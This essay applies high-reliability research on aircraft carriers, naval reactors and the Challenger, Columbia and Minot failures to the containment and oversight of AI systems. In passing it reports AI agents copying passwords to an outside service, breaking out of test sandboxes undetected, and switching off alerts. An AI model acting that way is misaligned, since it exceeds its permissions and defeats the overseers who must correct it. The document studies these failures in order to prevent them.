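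Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain how so many people watching one another help rather than get in the way. In their account, each person does their own task while keeping in mind how it connects with everyone else's, and adjusts it to suit the joint work. They called this heedful interrelating and argued that errors fall as it increases. A team can work together for years without becoming good at heedful interrelating. In the invented case, the sandbox engineer and the package team did their own tasks well but never considered how those tasks connected. The theory is harder to test than to illustrate, because an observer who already knows that the landings went well may be inclined to interpret everything the crew did as heedful.

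### Who may stop and who may restart

Despite the carrier's steep formal hierarchy, officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing, in person and by phone. Each resisted demands that would endanger their own unit, and a superior decided only when they deadlocked, which was rare. The Berkeley researchers had expected to hear a constant stream of formal orders.

Events on the flight deck move so fast that even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking anyone, when the circumstances call for it. Superiors may review and even criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Later writers on high-reliability organisations generalised this into the claim that in a crisis, decisions should move to the people on the front line who know most.

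Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object that the sailor can only call off a landing, not order a risky one to go ahead. Calling off a landing on a carrier almost always makes things safer, because there is usually little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport it can be dangerous, and pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot cannot see the whole airport, so the airport has to arrange its runways and procedures to make calling off a landing safe.

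This objection shows where the carrier rule applies to AI. Pausing a training run is expensive but seldom creates a new danger, so a junior analyst can safely have the right to do it. Whoever approves a restart, however, needs to know about the server, the model and the test together. A pause is also not enough once an agent has copied passwords to an outside service, as OpenAI's agents had by 20 July. Somebody then has to warn the owners and replace the passwords, and the analyst may have neither the information nor the authority to do that.

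### Training a crew that keeps leaving

A carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months, and half its officers leave each year. Rochlin and colleagues found several reasons why crews retained what they had learned despite this turnover. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often spend long careers in one speciality and carry their knowledge from ship to ship. Many officers have served on other carriers. People also leave a few at a time, so somebody aboard can always teach the newcomers.

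Nearly everyone on a carrier is both teaching and learning. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering one job, training juniors, and learning about the next job. Manuals forbid actions that have caused accidents, but they contain little about how thousands of tasks fit together, so the crew has to learn that at sea. After a refit, the crew spends many weeks handling single aircraft before working up to a crowded deck. One of the researchers tried the scale model that the crew uses to plan parking, and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

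Rochlin and his co-authors came to think that turnover helped. New officers question the usual way of doing things and old chiefs defend it, so they keep examining procedures that a settled crew might stop noticing. I find this plausible, but the study did not compare crews with high and low turnover. The same researchers also studied air traffic controllers, who change jobs much less often and also have a good record.

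Continuous training is also easy to cut. The Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They managed, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers warned that naval officers are reluctant to admit that a ship is not ready until the problem is serious. An AI company with a launch date would probably have the same trouble.

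### How Naval Reactors selects and trains

Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, can rely much less on learning from mistakes. NASA (2003) examined it during an exchange of safety practices with the Navy. A Naval Reactors official helped to write and check the description, so it is better evidence of how the programme is meant to work than of how it works when things go wrong.

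At least two senior engineers interview every officer who applies to operate reactors. The director of Naval Reactors, a four-star admiral, then personally interviews each one and makes the final decision. Engineers at headquarters go through a similar process, commit to five years, and spend six months at a reactor engineering school. Even the head of public communications is trained in nuclear engineering or a related field.

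Reactor crews get more than a year of classroom and practical training before they qualify, and they keep training afterwards. They also have to write critiques of their own mistakes, including many too small to report to headquarters. An examining board later reads these critiques to judge how well the crew finds its own faults, and it would question a crew that had none on file. This comes closer to measuring active scrutiny than checking whether a form is complete.

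The naval reactor programme has never had a reactor accident, so its staff study Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. By May 2003 one of its laboratories had held a three-hour seminar on *Challenger* 143 times, for more than 5,000 people. The seminar covers the engineering failure and then the discussion before the launch, with particular attention to how managers should encourage people who disagree to speak up.

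### Written agreement and a separate line to the top

An engineer at Naval Reactors headquarters who wants to approve a technical change writes a letter and circulates it to every section with a stake in the change. Nobody may approve anything by email. Each reviewer has to decide whether the change is acceptable in their own field and suitable overall. If they cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides. The director gets a copy of every letter when the engineer first circulates it, and can put it on hold.

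The recommendations behind these letters usually come from two laboratories, which must reach their own views without first asking headquarters what it would accept. On a new reactor design, one laboratory leads and the other reviews. This protects the independence that the three-checker calculation above depends on.

The safety section at Naval Reactors has no special veto. It advises and reviews as one of about 25 sections, while every engineer remains responsible for the safety of their own work. The whole organisation stands partly outside the chain of command that operates the ships. Its offices at shipyards and laboratories belong to headquarters, and their heads speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. The director serves for eight years and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gain little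 by hurrying. The example therefore supports spreading safety staff across an AI company's product teams only if the company has similar protections.

Ships must also report departures from normal operation, including staff errors. The most serious reports go straight to the director. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based reactors. It found that most concerned trivial matters, such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training, and that staff had reviewed them thoroughly. This evidence is more independent than the programme's own account.

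These small reports are valuable partly because a clean accident record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By 2003 the programme had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation. If the true rate were one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years, the programme would still have had about a 5% chance of reaching 5,400 without an accident. Thousands of reports about fuses and loose wires can reveal a decline in standards long before an accident does.

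### Five principles

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned research of this kind into general advice in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The book's five principles are vague unless they are tied to specific practices.

| Principle | Practice in the Navy | Possible equivalent in AI containment |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure: treat small faults and near misses as warnings | Reactor crews write up blown fuses and loose wires | Investigate failed attempts to leave a sandbox |
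| Reluctance to simplify: do not settle for the first label that fits | Different groups carry out separate analyses of reactor safety | Have someone read the transcript before closing an alert as "only a test" |
| Sensitivity to operations: watch what is happening rather than what the plan predicts | Sailors listen to the landing channel for anything unexpected | Read what agents write while a run is in progress |
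| Commitment to resilience: keep enough spare capacity to cope with trouble | Some units work below full capacity so that they can take over another's tasks | Put a second analyst on call at weekends |
| Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most about a problem decide | A junior sailor who sees a hazard stops flight operations | Page someone who knows the test as well as someone who knows security |

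In the last principle, Weick and Sutcliffe meant expertise about the immediate problem, which the least senior person in the room may have. Deferring to a captain's general expertise can kill people. A common pattern in airline accidents is that the captain makes a mistake and junior crew notice but are too timid to say so.

### Whether good organisation is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident, thought that some technologies would have accidents however well people ran them. He meant systems that are both complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it. In his view, small faults in such systems will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Adding backups may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated and can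 tempt people to take more risks.

Scott Sagan tested the optimistic reliability theory against the history of US nuclear weapons. The theory predicts that organisations learn from near misses, but Sagan found a series of near misses that organisations had explained in self-serving ways. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. As Leveson and colleagues note, readers can take Sagan's cases as proof of either luck or strong defences.

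They find the same problem on both sides of the debate. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but their accident records are good, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which he put in a category he considered safer, have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

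Leveson and her co-authors argue that the optimists mostly studied systems that were easier to run than they looked. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, so that controllers have time to correct mistakes. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when they could delay flights in bad weather with little harm. The organisations knew almost everything about their technology, which changed slowly, and safety was almost their only goal. Listing the habits of organisations picked for their good records also cannot show that the habits caused the records.

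The Berkeley researchers had already acknowledged some of this. In 1987 they wrote that civil air traffic control deliberately stays far from its limits, and they presented carriers as the harder case because carrier crews are inexperienced and the decks are crowded. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, concedes that the original studies covered only parts of organisations. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's jobs, so a good record on deck does not show that the ship navigates or handles weapons well.

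The more fundamental criticism is that a reliable organisation can still be unsafe. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) describe a high-reliability organisation as one whose output is dependable and varies little. A chemical plant could fit that description while poisoning its neighbours. Accidents also happen when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed after its legs produced an expected burst of noise as they unfolded. Following its specification, the software treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

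Similarly, making OpenAI's package server or the sandbox more reliable at its own job would not have closed the route through the server. Leveson and her co-authors would remove such hazards by design where possible, and they consider backup systems among the most expensive and least effective ways to make something safe. By that reasoning, it is better to run a test on stored copies of software packages, with no live connection, than to run it with an open connection and three monitors watching it.

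They also used a mathematical model of NASA's plans for returning to the Moon to test the effect of hurry. Pushing staff to finish sooner greatly harmed safety and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because mistakes created more work later. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. These results come from a simulation, but they give managers under production pressure a reason to doubt that skipping checks will save much time.

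### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals are a better test of these methods than carriers, because some hospitals adopted them after years without them. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, introduced a package of changes to its management and culture. It reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over eight or nine years. A serious safety event is a departure from the standard of care that reaches a patient and causes more than minor temporary harm.

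That would be a remarkable result, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison within a single organisation. Such a comparison cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years, or show which part of the package worked. Staff also have to judge whether each injury followed a departure from the standard of care, and they may judge differently if their managers want to report zero injuries of this kind. Hospitals can also reduce a few errors that are easy to count, such as surgical infections, while remaining bad at much else.

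Even if the figures are right, the improvement took most of a decade. An AI company that began a similar programme today would be applying it to very different models by the time the programme ended.

### What carries over to AI

Carriers, reactors and hospitals do similar work repeatedly, with the same goal each time, and failures usually show quickly. A carrier crew knows within seconds whether a landing went wrong, whereas Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for months. Without quick feedback, a team can practise a bad habit thousands of times and grow more confident in it.

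AI institutions repeat tests many thousands of times, but past successes are weaker evidence about the next run because the model, its tools and the time it has to work keep changing. To be 95% sure that its containment fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 runs of the same kind without a failure. It would also have to be able to tell that nothing had got out.

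Navy crews also live beside their reactors for two or three years at a time, and a sailor on deck can see what could hit him, whereas a mistake in a sandbox is more likely to hurt a stranger at another company. Everyone on a carrier agrees that an aircraft in the sea is a failure, but people who work on AI disagree about which dangers are real. Unlike aircraft, AI agents can act against the checks on them, and some have switched off alerts, so a containment institution cannot assume that its checks will fail only by chance.

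Kroll and colleagues argue that older safety methods still apply to AI, because AI systems consist not only of models but also of people, incentives and organisations, which safety science has studied for decades. They also want companies to tolerate and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. The incidents of 2026 mostly support this argument, since an unread message board and unclear authority to stop a run are ordinary organisational failures. But they deliberately set aside the dangers of hypothetical future AI, and their argument is weaker for a model that understands the checks and works against them.

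The practices most likely to transfer to AI institutions are those that do not depend on long experience with one machine. One is letting any analyst pause a run, provided managers treat a false alarm as the Navy treats a mistaken halt on deck. Another is having staff put their objections in writing before a restart. This would take a few hours, and the person who has to decide would see the impossible tasks and the longer working time. Reporting small deviations should also transfer, if the reports go to someone outside the team that wants the results.

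Drills may work better in AI than at sea. A navy cannot recreate a near miss exactly, but Anthropic and AISI have both replayed recordings of their incidents to see what the model would do. They could use the same recordings in unannounced drills for on-call staff, who would then get some of the feedback that real incidents give too rarely or too late.

Detailed checklists will transfer badly. Naval Reactors based its requirements on thousands of reactor-years of experience, and an AI company that copied the format without that experience would get more forms like the one the second approver filled in. Staff who find a rule pointless soon learn to ignore it, and they may then ignore other rules too. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old army story about an inspector who asks why one soldier in a gun crew does nothing during the drill. Only a veteran of the First World War can explain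 that the soldier's job was to hold the horses, which the army no longer used.

An AI rule can go out of date in months rather than decades, as happened with AISI's decision to leave internet access open. Naval Reactors encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reason for a technical decision. If AISI had written one for that setting and listed the models it applied to, the next test designer would have had a reason to question the setting before running Mythos 5.

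## How NASA came to accept known faults in the space shuttle

The *Challenger* seminar at Naval Reactors concerns an accident that engineers had warned about for more than eight years. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. All seven people aboard were killed. A 1977 test had revealed the fault in the joint. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, measured and analysed the damage that followed, but the flights continued.

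### The joint and its backup

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup for the first, and putty shielded both from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them. NASA also required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the mission could still end safely if a part failed.

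In the 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal at the joint bent apart instead of closing up as the designers had expected, which could leave the second ring without a surface to press against. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause much trouble. Leon Ray of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent up in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

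By 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the motor reached 40% of its maximum pressure. That December they officially reclassified the joint from a part with a backup to one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA headquarters waived the rule for it in March 1983, days before the sixth flight. Two officials told investigators that headquarters had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents carried the old classification long afterwards.

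### How damage became acceptable

Before each launch, the contractors' findings went up through the levels of NASA management in a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. These reviews dealt with four of the most important discoveries as follows.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of an O-ring, 0.053 inches deep | No mention in the next flight's review |
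| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Reviewers accepted that some erosion might recur |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in both boosters, after the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring that had never sealed, and erosion of the second | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for six flights |

After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed, and reviewers approved the next launch on the basis of this margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still work. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that this gave a margin of two and a half, because the worst erosion so far in a joint between cases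 was 0.053 inches. Measured against the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, the margin was 1.4.

These figures all concerned how much rubber a ring could lose before it leaked, and did not explain why gas was reaching the rings. Part of the cause was a safety check. Workers tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and they raised the pressure to make sure the putty was not hiding a leak. The air blew holes in the putty that later directed hot gas onto the rings. The share of flights with damage in the rocket's nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both admitted they had known about this effect.

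In April 1985 a sealing ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. Managers concluded that the leak check's pressure had been too low to expose a bad ring, so they raised it again.

### A constraint that stopped nothing

Mulloy responded to the April damage with a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for every flight. He told the Commission that the constraint meant checking that the latest damage was within NASA's experience. But each damaged shuttle that came home added to that experience, so the limit on acceptable damage rose as the damage got worse.

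The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed there, it should also have been suspect for the joints between cases, the kind that failed on *Challenger*.

NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about a launch constraint, but managers at that level did not know about this one. They had also missed most of the evidence about cold. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis had named low temperature as a concern, but by the time it reached the top review it was a single page that did not mention temperature.

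In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the company was still looking for a fix. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had requested the closure, why he had done so. He answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it his staff saw no open constraint when they reviewed *Challenger*.

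### The flights nobody plotted

On the evening before the launch, managers considered whether cold had caused the earlier damage. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had come back with damaged rings. The temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C) with no obvious pattern, so cold did not seem to matter much.

The Commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between cases, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

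The pattern is less clear if nozzle joints are counted too, because the Commission's table then shows damage on ten of the twenty warmer flights. All four cold flights also came after NASA raised the leak-check pressure, and the higher pressure alone could have caused the damage. But of the eleven warmer flights with the same pressure in the joints between cases, only two had damage there. An engineer with the full list could therefore have made a good case against launching in the cold, though no flight showed what would happen at the temperatures forecast for the next morning.

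The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents. Nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were unsolved, but unsolved tasks made up just 22% of the whole test. Without the 22% figure, an investigator reading the message board could not have known whether these tasks were unusually likely to cause trouble.

### The eve of the launch

The forecast for launch time on 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with metal moving away from it. In the booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the tests, it stayed in contact at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

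That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Testimony to the Commission describes the argument that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said the soot from the coldest flight was as black as coal, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch because it might delay the flight until April.

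Thiokol's staff left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. During the break, Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for a delay. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Lund later testified that his team had spent the evening trying to prove that the motor would fail, when it normally had to prove that the motor was ready. As at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the default was to go ahead unless someone proved there was a problem.

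Mulloy spoke to a more senior manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about half past eleven. He told Aldrich that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter settled at his own level.

### Gamblers or rule-followers

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next attempt seem safer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Diane Vaughan at first thought something similar. She was looking for an organisation that had broken rules, and NASA seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers", as she put it in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

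Vaughan changed her mind while studying the case. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Engineers and managers believed the flights were safe because their analysis supported this and the shuttles came back. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) gives three reasons why that belief formed and lasted.

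NASA came to accept known faults in the shuttle partly because of the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. The shuttle was a new design, so its engineers expected every flight to return with something damaged. They treated each new kind of O-ring damage as an increased risk, found a local cause, fixed it, and then reclassified the damage as acceptable. The next flight often returned without O-ring damage, which seemed to confirm their analysis. A sudden run of damage might have shaken their confidence, but the damage grew slowly and irregularly. Each decision to accept damage also became the starting point for the next decision.

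NASA's wider culture made it seem right to keep flying. In Vaughan's account, production pressure shaped what staff took for granted, rather than simply making managers choose the schedule over safety. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap, frequent service that would largely pay for itself, so staff accepted cost and schedule limits as given when they decided how much testing was reasonable. They also trusted numbers and correct procedure. Following every step reassured them that the answer was right, and they gave little weight to an engineer's worry if it had no numbers behind it.

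Structural secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the group. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied on each group's account of the parts it handled. They could challenge an analysis but could not repeat it independently. On the night before the Challenger launch, the participants were at three sites with no video link. While Thiokol's line was on mute, NASA staff could not hear its engineers objecting, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be cancelled.

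Vaughan accepted punishment as a way to hold people responsible but thought it would prevent little by itself. It might deter managers from knowingly gambling, but if she is right that NASA's managers had not done so, their replacements would see the same reports, feel the same pressures and probably approve the same flights.

Her explanation fits the years of reviews better than the gambling theory does. It explains why engineers, who gained little from keeping to the schedule, also signed the recommendations. But she also wrote that nobody had broken a rule, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding about the unreported launch constraint. The March 1983 waiver also looks more calculated than the rest, if the two officials were right about its purpose.

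Not everyone accepted the damage as normal. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report about slow progress on a fix with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until the fault was fixed, but he admitted to the Commission that he had not told the right people. An organisation can therefore treat a fault as normal while some of its members remain alarmed, if the people who make the decisions do not hear their concerns.

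### Foam and the second accident

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Vaughan compared the two accidents in a chapter of a history volume published by NASA (2006). She had worked for the board that investigated *Columbia* and had written most of the chapter about the parallels in its report. The board's agreement with her theory is therefore not independent support for it, though the history of the foam strikes is separate evidence.

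NASA's specifications did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had struck it since the first flight in 1981. The designers had planned to replace damaged heat-protection tiles between flights, so staff treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem from the beginning. Staff had written memos for years expressing concern about the O-ring damage, but Vaughan found no similar record for the foam.

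Engineers were worried after the strike on *Columbia*, and they had 16 days before it returned. They asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Managers turned them down, partly because the request had not gone through the proper channels, and asked for proof that the shuttle was in danger, which the pictures could have supplied. Taking the pictures would have meant turning the shuttle and extending the mission, which could have delayed a later launch.

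After *Challenger*, the Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each of its centres kept a separate safety organisation that depended on the activities it oversaw for funding. After later budget cuts, NASA had fewer safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors. A long run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Before the board reported in August 2003, many people at NASA still believed that the agency had changed too much for the two accidents to have anything in common.

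The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this system, Mulloy could not have imposed a constraint and then waived it himself.

Before the board's report came out, NASA heard that the board wanted some kind of new safety body and hurried to design one. It created an engineering centre to review recurring faults, which was useful but not what the board had in mind. Staff resisted the authority the board actually proposed because it did not fit their ideas about who should be accountable, and NASA was still setting it up when Vaughan wrote. The agency eventually put the authority under its chief engineer. From 2006 it worked mainly through the engineering departments at NASA's centres. These departments were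 closer to the daily work than a headquarters body would have been, but their funding was still separate from that of the programmes they checked.

NASA also tried to change its culture quickly. On 16 December 2003 it advertised for a contractor to study the problem, with proposals initially due by 6 January. It wanted data showing cultural change within six months, in time for a planned review of whether flights could resume.

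### Drift without a decision

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of decline more generally in 1997. In his model, a job can be done in many ways within three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation loses too much money, beyond another the staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers demand efficiency to limit the financial losses, and staff find easier ways to do things to keep their workload manageable. Both tend to bring the work closer to the boundary where accidents happen.

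People notice cost and effort every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until they cross it. Rasmussen thought that layers of protection could hide it further, because breaking one has no visible effect while another holds. In April 1985 the second O-ring held after the first had failed, and the shuttle returned safely. A sandbox with several layers could mislead an AI company in the same way. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps them going. Kroll and colleagues point out that organisations rarely include this effort in their estimates of risk, although following a procedure that seems unnecessary is also a kind of maintenance. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people how to work near it.

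Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure, and he studied what happens when several groups drift separately. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Over several years, each unit had adapted the rules to its own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, kept using one electronic identification code in an area where the fighter pilots expected another. These differences did no harm until the groups met, when each assumed the others were following the original plan.

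He also describes a danger that a review of one team would miss, because each team's shortcut may be sensible given how it thinks the others behave. The sandbox engineer and the package team in the invented case had this problem, and only a test of the whole route from the model to the internet would have found the hole.

### Drift or learning at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the conditions for the same decline. They name four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They draw the last mainly from the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator.

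For AI, they point to competition between companies and between the United States and China, and to models that pass their tests and are released without disaster. They also cite researchers who resigned because they thought products were taking priority over safety, and companies that write and enforce their own safety frameworks. This suggests that AI companies are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that any company has relaxed a particular standard. To show that, an outsider would need something like NASA's record of what staff first considered unacceptable and later allowed.

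Barkett and colleagues admit they have no decisive evidence of drift. The resignations and policy revisions could be signs of it, but they could also be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did, and that AI faults are harder to measure than wear in a rubber ring.

They say their paper is, to their knowledge, the first to apply the theory at length to leading AI companies. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already applied it to a narrower problem. He argued, in an essay Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that companies trust language models' output too much because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

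Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of companies' safety frameworks to distinguish drift from learning. If a company is learning, its revisions would follow new safety information, and its danger thresholds would become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions would follow competitors' moves, the wording would become more permissive, and clauses that allow the company to adjust to its rivals would become more entrenched. They did not run this test, but some revisions are documented well enough to try it.

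OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, Barkett and colleagues would count this kind of clause as a sign of drift.

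Anthropic's revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 also points towards competition. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back if its safeguards were not ready. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do so regardless of what others did, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The revision also introduced the regular Risk Reports, which gave outsiders more to examine, so a researcher would have to code it as both looser and stricter.

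The April 2026 revision let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of those reports, which strengthened the policy without an obvious competitive motive. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework after a safety event, the July breach. But a company embarrassed in public has reasons to publish stricter rules even if it has learned nothing, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of legitimacy would predict.

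The results are mixed, and there are too few revisions to settle the question. AI companies release models so often that a researcher could find a rival's launch shortly before almost any revision. A fair test would fix the time window in advance and have people judge whether each change was stricter without knowing when it was made.

The two competitive clauses also do not fit the theory well. Vaughan described people who did not notice that their standards were falling, but a company that publishes a clause about its competitors has noticed the pressure and decided how far to give way to it. That decision may be wise or reckless, but it is closer to deliberate calculation than to the normalisation of deviance.

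Anyone who applied this test to NASA's own documents would have been misled. The fail-safe rule of 1977 still applied when *Challenger* flew. The main revision to the joint's rating, in December 1982, made the rating stricter in response to new test results, which Barkett and colleagues would count as learning. The decline occurred in a waiver three months later, in the damage limits that reviewers accepted, and in an entry that recorded an unsolved problem as closed.

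The equivalent records at an AI company would be its exceptions to the rules, the alerts its analysts dismissed, and the reasons they gave. AISI decided to leave internet access open, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid flags; neither required a change to a published framework. An auditor could take the first twenty dismissed alerts of a given type and the latest twenty, remove the dates, and ask an experienced analyst which deserved investigation. If many more of the recent ones did, the company's standard would have slipped, even if its framework had not changed.

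## How checks on US nuclear weapons became routine

Crews who handled nuclear weapons at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota gradually dropped parts of the required checks, and the records barely showed it, whereas NASA's reviewers wrote down the faults they accepted. On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, without its crew knowing. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after removing their warheads, but Minot had sent six that still had them. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours.

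### The wrong six missiles

The missiles travel in packages of six, called pylons, which crews attach under the bomber's wings. Two pylons were due to fly that day. According to the Air Force's investigation, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the squadron that maintained them had a formal weekly schedule that nobody followed. Supervisors came to planning meetings with blank notebooks and worked from slides that a very junior airman had prepared.

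In mid-August, supervisors replaced one of the two pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. Somebody updated the detailed task list but not the slides, which still listed the original pylon. Technicians removed the warheads from the replacement. A week later, supervisors used the old slides to plan the move, so the schedule that the wing commander approved contained the error. An auditor who compared the move with the approved schedule would therefore have found that they matched.

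On the morning of 29 August, a maintenance chief told the deputy head of the handling section by telephone that the pylon had never been through her shop. He checked a schedule on a shared drive and could not find the pylon there either. The team at the shelter told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the pylon was on the whiteboard in his section. He checked the whiteboard and another schedule, decided the team was right, and took no further action. Raaberg had no doubt that the chief would have stopped the move if the deputy had called her back. The deputy had used the whiteboard as a second source, but it had been copied from the slides and contained the same mistake.

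Several other people should have caught the error by looking at the missiles or at the tracking system.

| Who should have checked | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Handling team | Shine a flashlight into a small window on every missile in the shelter before doing anything else | The pylon left after 22 minutes, although a full check takes about 45. Crews had got used to starting the next job during the check |
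| Tow driver | Check the payload before connecting the trailer | Connected it without checking. Drivers often relied on the handling team's check |
| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon's status before allowing the move | Gave permission without looking. Nobody had trained controllers to do this |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Check the payload on taking over the missiles | Did not check. Crews no longer had to sign for bomber weapons at each handover |
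| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the harmless pylon, and said that the training had taught spot checks |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm the navigator's check and record it | Made no entry |

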